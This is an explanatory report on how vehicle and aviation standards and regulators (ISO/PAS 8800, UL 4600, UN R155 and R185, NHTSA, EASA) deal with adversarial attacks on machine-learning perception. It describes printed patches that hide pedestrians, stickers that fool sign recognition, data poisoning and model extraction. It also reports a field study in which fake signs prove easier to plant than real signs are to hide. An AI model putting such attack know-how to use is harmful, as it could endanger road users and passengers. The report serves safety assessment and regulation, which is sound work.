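Researchers have printed patterns that stop detectors from recognising the person who carries or wears them. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) is a recent example of this work. A transferable pattern also works on models other than the one it was designed to fool, so an attacker who had one would not need the taxi company's model.

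The pattern cannot be added to the table of weather conditions because nobody can reliably estimate its share of encounters. Today that share is probably close to zero. If one person in 1,000 wore a pattern that always worked, the camera's average miss rate would roughly double, but the wearer's own chance of being missed by the camera would rise from less than one in 1,000 to certainty. If the pattern affects only the camera, lidar and radar would still detect all but one in 10,000 wearers.

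The security team therefore assesses the pattern in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). People have little reason to make themselves invisible to cars, so the team should also consider an attacker who puts the pattern on other people's belongings, such as umbrellas handed out at a station. Such an attack could be fatal. To rate its feasibility, the team considers the skill, time, equipment, access and knowledge of the target that the attacker would need. Designing a pattern takes an expert, but anyone with a printer can use a published one.

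Pavlitska and colleagues did both kinds of analysis for the camera system of a self-driving car. One scenario in the TARA is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road. They rate its impact as high, its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get physically close, and the resulting risk as high. The feasibility rating may be too low for a public road, where anyone can get close to a parked car or walk past a moving one. They rate data poisoning as more feasible, because manipulated images are easy to slip into a dataset.

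They also enter the same weakness in the safety analysis as a crafted input that causes a crash, and rate its controllability C3 because a Level 4 car has no driver to take over. Exposure is harder to rate because it measures how often a driving situation comes up, and an attacker can create the situation at will.

A checklist of ordinary cyberattacks could easily miss this kind of threat. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) proposes a more systematic TARA that combines STRIDE, a list of six types of threat to software, with CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns. But a person wearing a printed coat does not break into any system. Pavlitska and colleagues classify a crafted object under the integrity of sensor data, although the camera accurately records what is in front of it.

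If the security team decides to reduce the risk, it should pass a requirement back to the AI team. A useful requirement would state the largest pattern to consider, where it may appear on the body, how much the attacker knows about the model, and the share of wearers the taxi must still detect. The AI team could then attack its own detector with printed patterns and measure the result. Pavlitska and colleagues are less specific. Their safety goal is to "ensure robustness" against adversarial manipulation, and they list adversarial training and physical robustness as treatments, without figures. ISO gives no figures either, and explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable level of risk.

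### Data, argument and monitoring

Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers have to specify and check data much as they would a mechanical part. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, each safety requirement needs a two-way link to the dataset requirements. If the taxi must detect people in glare, somebody has to specify how many glare images the dataset needs and verify that it contains them. The developer also analyses the dataset for gaps that could make the car unsafe, though a dataset without gaps can still contain a backdoor.

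The developer then gathers the results into an assurance argument, similar to a safety case for the AI element. The example in ISO's final draft includes "assurance claim points", where the developer gives separate reasons for trusting an assumption, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. The taxi's argument should have a claim point for the assumption that lidar and radar detect the people the camera misses.

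After release, the company has to monitor the element, collect data from the road and respond to unacceptable risks. Abbaspour and colleagues note that any modified AI system must be approved again before it goes back into use. The company gives this approval through its own process, but the rule is clearer than the FDA's guidance on retrained models.

A detector that misses a person records nothing, so monitoring its output alone would not reveal the failure. The taxi company would have to compare the camera's detections with lidar and radar and save every case in which they disagree. This would catch many natural failures, and might also catch the first person wearing a coat printed with an adversarial pattern if an engineer looks at individual cases.

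### UL 4600

UL 4600 applies to the whole vehicle and the services it depends on. The current edition, UL (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient by themselves from Level 3 upwards and presents UL 4600 as a supplement to them. A developer can use the results of its work under the two ISO standards as evidence in its UL 4600 safety case.

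Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement and then lists prompts, which are topics for the developer to consider. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each prompt is graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. UL calls the lists incomplete and expects developers to add to them.

The vehicle does not have to handle everything on the lists, but the developer must consider each prompt and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer can exclude a condition from the ODD, but must argue that the exclusion is safe. In UL's example, a developer that excludes snow must still deal with snow that nobody forecast. It might argue that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and offer evidence that snow is rare enough in that area for the occasional stop to be acceptable.

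A developer could try to exclude adversarial patterns in the same way, but the argument would be much weaker. A car can usually detect snow, whereas a successful pattern leaves no sign that anything is wrong. There are also no records of how often people wear coats printed with these patterns that are comparable to weather records for snow.

UL 4600 leaves most information security out of scope, but it requires a security plan and includes prompts on security problems that may be peculiar to autonomous vehicles. Physical attacks, foreseeable abuse, malicious physical acts by people and misleading sensor data are in scope. A printed pattern fits several of these descriptions, so UL 4600 covers it more clearly than ISO/PAS 8800 does. Pavlitska and colleagues report that UL 4600 names adversarial vulnerability as a challenge of neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims.

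UL 4600 sets no pass mark for adversarial robustness. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined the free voting draft (UL, 2019), which is nearly identical to the first edition. The draft prescribes no particular perception tests. To support the claim that perception works acceptably, a developer must report at least how often the system misses objects and how often it detects objects that are not there. Other measures, such as robust accuracy under a stated attack, are optional. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for sensors, safety cases and assessment.

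A developer even has some freedom to decide what "safe" means. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the definition in UL 4600, under which a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case. UL treats how much risk society should accept as a legal and policy question outside the standard. Two taxi companies could therefore both conform to UL 4600 even if one accepts ten times as many undetected pedestrians as the other.

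### Who uses these documents

There is little public evidence that developers use UL 4600. Two statements, one from an Uber executive and one from the robotaxi company Waymo, discuss the standard without declaring conformity to it. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, sat on the UL 4600 panel and praised the standard for forcing developers to structure their safety argument. He also told Mobility Engineering Tech, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." Uber agreed to sell the unit later in 2020. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes UL 4600 as a "suggested standard" and stresses that it prescribes no overall design process.

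Three demonstrations, by Hawkins, Abbaspour et al., and Skoglund et al., show how a company could apply ISO/PAS 8800. None of them assesses a product on sale.

UL 4600 does not require developers to reveal technical details of the safety case to the public or to any outside party, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* by Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard's text. The assessment report gives the degree of conformity but not the contents of the safety case. Even a published report might therefore not show whether anyone had tested the pedestrian detector against adversarial inputs.

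### The dispute over safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long warned that people who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. They may do so in good faith. An engineer who needs to support the claim "the taxi detects pedestrians" will naturally collect successful detections, and a few weak PGD attacks that fail to fool the model would seem to support the claim too.

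In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case should have identified the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. He also criticised the independent adviser for failing to challenge their work.

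Supporters of UL 4600 can reply that its prompts make it harder to overlook an inconvenient topic and that it requires an independent assessor. Developers also track safety performance indicators, which are in-service measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. For the taxi, one indicator could be the number of people per 100,000 kilometres whom lidar detects but the camera misses. If that number rises above the level in the safety case, the company has to revise the argument or the vehicle.

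The assessor is a weaker safeguard than the job title suggests. According to Koopman (2021), the assessor may work for the developer and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team do the detailed technical assessment. An assessor in that role would notice if the safety case omitted adversarial patterns, but might not notice that the developer had tested for them with a weak attack. Even specialists have often tested their published defences with weak attacks.

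Indicators are harder to bias because the developer does not choose what happens on the road. They work well for glare and rain, which occur often enough to measure. For hostile inputs, a year without incidents may only mean that nobody has tried an attack, and the first incident recorded could be fatal.

A better answer to Leveson's objection is to make somebody responsible for proving the claim wrong. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on Assurance 2.0, a method in which developers record "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and must answer each one. "A printed coat hides its wearer from the camera" would be a defeater for the pedestrian detector. To answer it, the taxi company could pay a separate team to design the most effective coat it can, then report how often the taxi still stops for someone wearing it.

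## Vehicle approval law and attacks on cars in service

No law obliges the taxi company to pay for such a coat. Countries differ in what an authority can demand before the taxi carries passengers. The EU, Japan, South Korea and many others apply UN Regulations under a 1958 agreement, and a manufacturer with an approval from one of their authorities can sell the vehicle in the others. The United States is not party to that agreement and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, overseen by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

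### UN Regulation 155

Regulation 155 (R155) is the binding UN rule on deliberate attacks. The current text is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum where countries agree on vehicle rules. R155 covers almost any road vehicle with at least one electronic control unit. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the vehicle security company VicOne, it has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

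The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes it uses to find and treat risks, test vehicles, and watch for attacks as long as any car of a given type is in use. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, audits these processes. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority must withdraw it if the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements.

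The manufacturer then applies for approval of the vehicle type. It must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test that the protection works. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the defences on a vehicle, either itself or together with the manufacturer. These tests concentrate on risks rated high in the assessment.

The manufacturer's own ratings therefore influence what the authority tests. Pavlitska and colleagues rated the risk from a sticker that makes a car register the road as empty as high, so an authority would have reason to test the defence against it. A manufacturer that considered the same attack harder to carry out could rate the risk as medium, and the authority might never test that defence. The authority tests only to confirm that the manufacturer has implemented the measures in its documents, and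 the manufacturer must show that those measures are effective.

R155 has no pass criteria for these tests. Each authority sets its own minimum performance criteria and uploads them to a secure database, where other authorities have 14 days to comment. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) has published its procedure, with separate report templates for the audit and the vehicle test. But manufacturers' files are largely confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any authority has asked for tests that attack a camera's neural network.

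### Altered scenes and the threat list

An annex to R155 lists nearly 70 examples of attacks and weaknesses that every manufacturer must consider. Most concern hacked servers, false messages, malicious updates and stolen keys. The list does not include altered road signs, printed patterns or any other manipulation of the scene in front of a camera.

A few R155 entries come close to covering such attacks. One covers false messages from an impersonator, such as fake satellite signals or fake warnings from other cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), on a website that tracks vehicle rules, records that the countries applying R155 adopted clearer explanations of these spoofing threats in 2023, but the entry still concerns messages. Another covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. The closest entry covers physical manipulation and gives the example of a magnet that falsifies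 a gearbox sensor's reading. A sticker on a stop sign also deceives a sensor system by physical means, but the attacker never touches the car.

The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", and the authority must refuse approval if the assessment is not exhaustive. An authority could cite these requirements to insist on an analysis of altered signs. The manufacturer might object that R155 defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and that a sticker does not threaten any component. The magnet example weakens that objection, because the magnet need not damage the gearbox sensor either. Still, no rule explicitly requires the manufacturer to include altered scenes in its assessment.

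The general duty fits altered scenes better than the listed defences do. To guard against false messages, the vehicle must verify where a message came from and that nobody has changed it, but a stop sign has no signature to verify. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources to detect falsified vehicle data, which is more useful here. The taxi could check its camera against lidar for pedestrians and against a map for stop signs.

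After approval, the manufacturer must keep looking for new attacks, respond to serious ones within a reasonable time, and report to the authority at least once a year. It would find it hard to justify leaving a published attack on its own model out of that report. The manufacturer must also notify the authority of any change to the vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity performance, and the authority can then ask for more tests. Retraining the pedestrian detector would require notification only if the manufacturer or the authority regards the detector's weakness to printed patterns as a cybersecurity matter.

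### Approval of automated driving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within a motorway lane until it asks the driver to take over. The United Nations (2020) gives 22 January 2021 as the date the regulation took effect and lists 57 parties. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety concept, runs track tests such as braking for an obstacle or reacting to a car that cuts in, and observes the system on public roads. Regulation 157 relies on Regulation 155 for protection against attacks.

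EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles and taxis, and also combines an audit with track and road tests. According to its recitals, these systems are too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone, so the manufacturer must also supply documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable safety risks.

In June 2026, countries adopted broader UN rules for automated driving in two versions with the same technical basis. UN Regulation 185 (R185) falls under the 1958 agreement and binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to adopt it into national law. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the vote on R185 was unanimous, and 13 countries,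 including those three, voted for GTR 26.

R185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, R185 takes effect in late January 2027.

Both versions require a safety management system and a safety case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must support the safety case with simulation, track tests and road tests, and the authority audits whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The vehicle must also have cybersecurity capabilities. Neither version prescribes fixed test procedures. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group told the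 UN forum that the drafts rely more heavily on safety management, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

The overall benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. This ought to help an authority that worries about adversarial examples, because a person still recognises a stop sign with a few stickers on it, and a car that drives past the sign does worse than the benchmark there. But under draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the human driver is a general comparison, and the manufacturer has to explain how it applies the concept. A manufacturer could argue that its car is safer than a person overall, even if stickers sometimes cause it to miss a sign.

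Countries have already begun discussing amendments. In September the UK pointed out that some requirements in R185 have no matching assessment provision. In October Japan proposed examining "end-to-end" systems, in which a single model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Japan is concerned that it is hard to see how such a model reached a decision or to reproduce its failures.

The Netherlands has proposed auditing manufacturers' AI processes, including data, training and monitoring, instead of writing AI tests for each product. Manufacturers would not need a new approval every time they update a model, so they could release improvements more quickly. But an authority could then approve a company's process without anybody testing the latest model against attacks. Countries that adopt the idea should at least require the process to include repeated attack tests.

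| Text | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | Binding where countries apply it | In force |
| UN Regulation 157, lane keeping | Binding where countries apply it | In force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles | Binding in the EU | In force |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Binding where countries apply it, once in force | Objections possible until late January 2027 |
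| Global Technical Regulation 26, automated driving | Each country decides whether to adopt it | Adopted in June 2026 |
| New NHTSA guidance on automated driving | Voluntary | Comments open until 31 July 2027 |

### NHTSA's role

The United States has no equivalent of R155, and its vote for GTR 26 doesn't create one. The vote does start a process in which, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement should begin work on adopting some or all of a new regulation or state in writing why it cannot.

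No federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA has since been updating its voluntary guidance, and its 31 July call for comments lists 15 possible chapters, including safety cases, safety management systems and testing methods, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. None of the chapter titles mentions cybersecurity, although NHTSA could cover attacks under testing. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes the agency's separate study of how 81 existing safety standards apply to new vehicle designs, particularly those with automated driving.

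NHTSA can order a recall of vehicles already on the road even if they break no specific standard, so it could act on a camera that is unusually easy to fool. It also collects incident reports on automated and assisted driving, and in 2026 it asked for permission to continue doing so for another three years, with a lighter reporting burden and more focus on safety-critical information.

### Attacks on traffic-sign recognition

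For years, researchers have fooled cars already on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee made older Teslas read a 35 mph limit as 85 by putting a strip of tape on the sign. Such demonstrations usually involved a single model, so they revealed little about how common the weakness was.

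For the first larger test, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from leading brands. They do not identify the four but list five candidates from model years 2023 and 2024: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised both stop signs and speed limits, one recognised only stop signs, and two recognised only speed limits.

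The researchers tried to stop the cars from detecting signs. They reproduced three published attacks and computed each pattern on two publicly available detectors, because they had no access to the cars' own software. They then drove towards the altered signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and did three runs for each combination.

Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, 28 failed in every run. The other two, which involved the same car and the stop sign, succeeded in every run. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for tests on unfamiliar detectors. The published rates also did not reliably predict which attacks would work. One of the two successful attacks had a published rate of only 18.9%, while the attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, never fooled any car.

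Each combination was run only three times, and an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about 5% of the time. The 28 failures make it unlikely that these attacks work reliably on most of the cars, but they do not rule out occasional success.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. That estimate is generous, because they count every car sold by all five candidate brands although they tested only one model from each of four.

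### Why cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory of signs they had detected helped defeat the attacks. To check, they showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there, and kept it in memory until they had passed its location, however long that took.

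Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to work during the entire approach. A fake sign needs to fool the car only once. If an attack works with probability x in each of m independent stretches of the approach, the chances of success are

hiding a sign: xᵐ

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 0.5 and five stretches, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but gets a fake one accepted 97% of the time.

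Outdoor tests on detectors outside the cars show how much an attack's measured success depends on whether it is averaged or scored over the whole approach to a sign. Even with full access to the detector, one attack hid a stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its average was 57%, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was below 7%. For the best of the three attacks, the average was 87% and the whole-approach estimate was 45%. The same research team's fake-sign attack, scored over the whole approach, had an estimated success rate of 88% with full access and 64% on unfamiliar detectors.

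Those last figures suggest fake signs deserve more attention than hidden ones, but Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the cars. Memory also cannot explain all the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop signs had memory.

The low speed may also have helped the cars detect the signs. A car that starts 50 metres from a sign has about 22 seconds to detect it at 5 mph, but only about three at 35 mph. Hiding attacks might therefore work more often at normal speeds.

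### How much danger this adds up to

The study gives good reasons to think that laboratory results overstate the danger. Most attacks failed, and an attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to its driver. None of the cars ran a stop sign in traffic. An attentive driver would see the sign and brake. A driverless taxi has no such driver, but it may have lidar and a map of stop signs.

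Attackers also have easier options. They can cover or remove the sign, which also misleads human drivers. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, a method that requires no knowledge of machine learning.

However, the average over four cars doesn't matter to an attacker, because anyone can rent the vulnerable model, as the researchers did, try six printed signs and keep the two that work. Other cars of that model with the same software would probably miss the same signs. People may also be slower to report a stop sign with stickers than a missing one, because it still looks like a stop sign.

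This matters more as fleets grow. CTV News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that China and the United States had 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, and a forecast of between 700,000 and 3 million worldwide by 2035. A flaw in a shared model could affect every taxi that passes the same altered sign, whereas a worn brake usually endangers one vehicle at a time. If the operator finds the flaw, it can update the whole fleet at once, though retraining could create another.

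For today's cars with attentive drivers, the sceptics have the stronger case. For driverless fleets, the shared flaw is the greater worry, but Wang and colleagues tested no robotaxis, so their results provide little evidence about it. An approval authority could start to gather that evidence with little effort, since the attack tests took 90 slow drives past printed signs in a car park. R155 clearly allows an authority to run tests like these on a vehicle.

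### Recalls and investigations

No publicly known recall or defect investigation has been attributed to an adversarial example. Natural disturbances, however, have prompted official action. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in sun glare, fog or dust.

A recall could come before any crash. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. The hack was conventional and had a software fix, so the manufacturer knew what to repair. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of all four cars, but to remove the weakness, a maker would probably have to retrain its detector and test it against new attacks.

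The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A sign altered with stickers might cause a near miss that nobody reports, or the attacker might remove the stickers before investigators arrive. The new UN rules require manufacturers to report significant safety events, but the guidance on what counts as a cyber incident is still changing. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* refers to threats to safety-relevant control units, and a manufacturer might not count a sticker on a sign as one.

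R185 will also require automated vehicles to store safety-relevant data. A record of only the objects the car detected would look the same whether stickers or glare had hidden a stop sign. If the vehicle also saves the camera images, investigators can look for stickers and run the same model on them again.

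## EASA's objectives for learned components in aviation

Unlike the FDA and the UN vehicle rules, EASA lists adversarial test cases among the evidence it expects for a learned component. But the list is in a non-binding concept paper, and the applicant chooses the attacks and the pass mark. For now, EASA does not accept learned components in the most critical functions, and this restriction probably does more than the tests to limit what an attacker could achieve.

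### A concept paper, not yet a rule

EASA published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. It contains objectives for applicants and "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's suggested ways to meet them. EASA describes the objectives as usable but not definitive, and does not promise approval to applicants who follow them. Until formal rules exist, EASA can apply the objectives to individual projects through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the applicant will address an unusual issue.

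The levels in the title describe how much a system does by itself. At Level 1 it assists a person who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2 it can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it. EASA does not yet accept models that keep learning in service.

A hypothetical Level 1 product illustrates the process. It is a camera system that finds the runway and shows the pilot whether the aircraft is lined up with it. One of the use cases in Issue 02 is a similar landing aid, which EASA studied with the company Daedalean.

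### From requirements to the installed model

Engineers normally treat errors in aircraft software as development mistakes instead of giving the software a failure rate. To remove these mistakes, they follow a disciplined process, drawn as a V, in which they break requirements down into code and then test from the code back up to the requirements. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, considers standards such as DO-178, the main one for airborne software, insufficient for AI because AI developers start from data instead of requirements.

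EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the activities that justify confidence in a trained model and the process that produced it. The applicant has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs as required, generalises and is robust. A model generalises if it performs about as well on new inputs as on those its developers used. EASA presents learning assurance as a W-shaped diagram, with extra steps for data and training between the requirements and the finished software.

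For the runway finder, the team first writes the safety, security and performance requirements and defines the operational design domain (ODD). EASA wants the ODD defined as a set of parameters with ranges. Some parameters describe the outside world, such as distance from the runway and visibility, and others the sensor, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. One range can depend on another; for example, the team might allow low sun only in clear air.

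The team then collects and labels images, records where each came from and protects them from corruption. It divides them into training, validation and test sets, and no image in the test set may appear in the other two. Before training, the team also chooses how it will measure robustness and what levels it will accept. It trains the model, compares versions on the validation images and verifies the chosen one on the test images.

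To run the trained model on an aircraft computer, engineers freeze its parameters, convert it to another format and may simplify its arithmetic. They verify the installed model again, first by itself and then with the camera and the rest of the system. Finally, they check that their data and tests covered the ODD.

That last check is difficult. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach EASA suggests, which is to divide the ODD into small boxes and examine the data and the model's stability in each. If the runway finder's ODD has eight parameters, dividing each into ten intervals produces 100 million boxes.

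To assess the trained model's performance, EASA asks only for tests that cover all pairs of parameters. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, each with 100 combinations of intervals, so the tests must cover 2,800 combinations, and a single image covers 28 of them. A test set could meet this requirement and still miss a failure that occurs only when rain, low sun and a wet runway coincide. Even a test set that covered all 100 million combinations of the eight parameters' intervals could include no attacks, because the pattern an attacker might lay beside the runway is not one of the parameters.

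### The robustness objectives

EASA distinguishes stability, which concerns fluctuations the developer can anticipate, from robustness in adverse conditions. The table lists the main objectives, numbered as in Issue 02.

| Objective | What the applicant examines | Disturbances EASA mentions |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Replaced training data, noise, wrong labels, random starting values |
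| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Sensor noise and similar fluctuations, throughout the ODD |
| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model | Snow, fog, unfamiliar inputs, adversarial cases |
| IMP-09 | Stability of the installed model | Sensor noise and similar fluctuations, throughout the ODD |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the installed model | Snow, fog, unfamiliar inputs |

For LM-11, the team might train the runway finder ten times with different random starting values, or with 1% of the labels changed, and compare the resulting models. If the models differ widely, the performance of any one of them depends partly on chance. This analysis provides little evidence about vulnerability to data poisoning, because an attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the images and labels deliberately.

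For LM-12, the team disturbs the inputs of the finished model. EASA wants the size of the disturbance to represent the ODD, so a team that measures camera noise of up to 2 brightness steps would test at about that level. It could add random noise to its test images, but this would provide almost no evidence of robustness against an attacker. It could instead prove that changing each pixel by up to 2 steps never moves the estimated runway position by more than a stated distance. The proof would cover both hostile and natural changes of that size, but only changes to the images the team checked.

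*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can establish correct behaviour across a large input space. It gives this as the reason for research on formal verification. Proofs would also be insufficient for the runway finder, because its operational design domain (ODD) contains far more images than anyone could check.

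LM-13 is the objective that mentions adversarial cases, which EASA defines as cases that do not follow from the requirements but may affect the component's behaviour. This definition covers more than attacks. A newly painted taxiway that looks like a runway would qualify, so an applicant could fill the category with unusual scenes that involve no attacker. EASA clearly intends to include attacks too, because it suggests using optimisation tools to imitate an adversary who searches for an input that makes the model fail.

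Its example of such a tool is mixed-integer linear programming. The tool represents the network as a set of linear equations, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU neuron is active. It then searches the allowed range for an input that makes the network's answer wrong. If the search finishes without finding one, this proves that the network answers correctly throughout that range. EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13, but notes that they appear to work only for local evaluations.

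When the tool finds failing inputs, EASA suggests adding them to the training data and retraining the model. The team should then attack the retrained model from scratch, since handling the old adversarial examples correctly is weak evidence that it will handle new ones. EASA also warns that going back to change the data or the training may invalidate the test set, in which case the team needs a new one.

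LM-13 does not specify the type of attack, the size of the disturbance, the attacker's knowledge or the share of inputs on which the model must withstand the attack. The applicant sets the acceptable level of robustness under LM-02. An applicant could run a single-step attack at 1/255 on a few hundred images and say that it has included adversarial cases, as it could under the ISO/IEC draft. An EASA specialist could object, but would have to rely on engineering judgement.

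EASA's suggestions for the installed model do not include adversarial cases. This omission matters because converting the model for aircraft hardware can round millions of parameters. The rounding may barely change accuracy on ordinary images while moving some images closer to the boundary between a right and a wrong answer, and a proof about the original parameters no longer applies. Another objective, IMP-06, could address this. Under IMP-06, the applicant lists the properties the model should keep and verifies that the conversion has preserved them. EASA expects this to need specific verification methods, such as formal methods. If the applicant lists robustness to a stated attack, it has to check that robustness again on the installed model.

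### The security objectives

Issue 02 has three objectives for information security. The applicant identifies security risks that could affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning (IS-01), documents how it will deal with those risks (IS-02), and verifies that its security controls work (IS-03).

EASA suggests considering evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks. In an oracle attack, the attacker queries the model, as in model extraction. EASA warns that this can help the attacker prepare an evasion attack and can reveal commercial secrets. Anyone who bought a second-hand runway finder could query it on the ground for as long as they liked, and query limits, a common defence for online services, might be hard to enforce.

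EASA refers to a list of controls from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and mentions a technique called STRIP for verifying them against poisoning. The tester blends an image with several others and observes the model's outputs. The outputs normally vary, but if the image contains a backdoor's trigger, they tend to stay the same. STRIP is useful when the tester has an image containing the trigger, so a team that checks only its own clean test images could find nothing wrong with a poisoned model.

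For evasion, EASA refers back to the adversarial cases in LM-13, so safety and security engineers work on the same test. This is an advantage over the car standards, where adversarial examples can be missed because each team leaves them to the other. The shared test works best if the teams use the threats from IS-01 to design the attacks for LM-13. For the runway finder, the security team might specify an attacker who has a copy of the model and can lay sheets of printed fabric up to 10 metres wide outside the airport fence. The safety team would then know what to simulate and print.

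It is less clear whether the older security rules for aircraft would cover that fabric. EASA's certification specifications for large aircraft and helicopters deal with "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", and printed fabric is not electronic. In Issue 02, EASA describes evasion as finding small perturbations that greatly change the output, and a 10-metre sheet is not small. The general wording of IS-01 is broad enough to include the fabric, but an applicant would have some grounds for leaving it out.

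EASA acknowledges that no recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that the protection of a machine learning application may degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. Both statements fit the history of published defences, many of which failed once researchers designed attacks for them. Aircraft often fly for decades, so a model that resists every known attack when it is approved may face much better ones later.

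EASA concludes that a system with a learned component should fail safely and securely when it meets an attack its designers did not foresee. It also wants organisations to give suppliers, users and others, such as researchers who manage to fool the runway finder, a way to report possible vulnerabilities.

### Error rates and the safety assessment

Aviation safety engineers need failure probabilities because failures with worse effects must be rarer. Under objective SA-01, the applicant lists the ways a learned component can fail and estimates how likely each one is. For example, a component that locates runways might miss a runway or report it in the wrong place. The second failure is worse because the pilot may not notice it.

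The team measures the error rate during development and adds an allowance for how much worse the model may do in service. This allowance is the generalisation gap. Under LM-04, the applicant should provide a bound on the gap, in the form

P( gap < ε ) > 1 − δ.

P is the probability over possible data sets of the same size. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, at most one data set in 20 would give a gap of 1 percentage point or more. If the safety assessment allows a misplaced runway in 2% of images, the measured error must then be 1% or less.

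EASA gives a classical formula for ε that depends on the model family and the amount of training data:

ε = √( (v × log(2N/v) + log(1/δ)) / N ).

N is the number of training examples and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the model family can fit. For v = 10,000 and a million training images, ε is 23 percentage points, far too large to be useful. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 1.2 billion images. Image-processing networks usually have much higher VC dimensions. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

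A bound from a separate test set is much tighter because it does not depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, 15,000 independent test images are enough to say with 95% confidence that the error rate in service is at most 1 percentage point above the measured rate. The images must come from the same distribution as those the camera will see in service. EASA mentions this kind of bound as an interim solution, with the drawback that the applicant needs a large test set as well as its training data.

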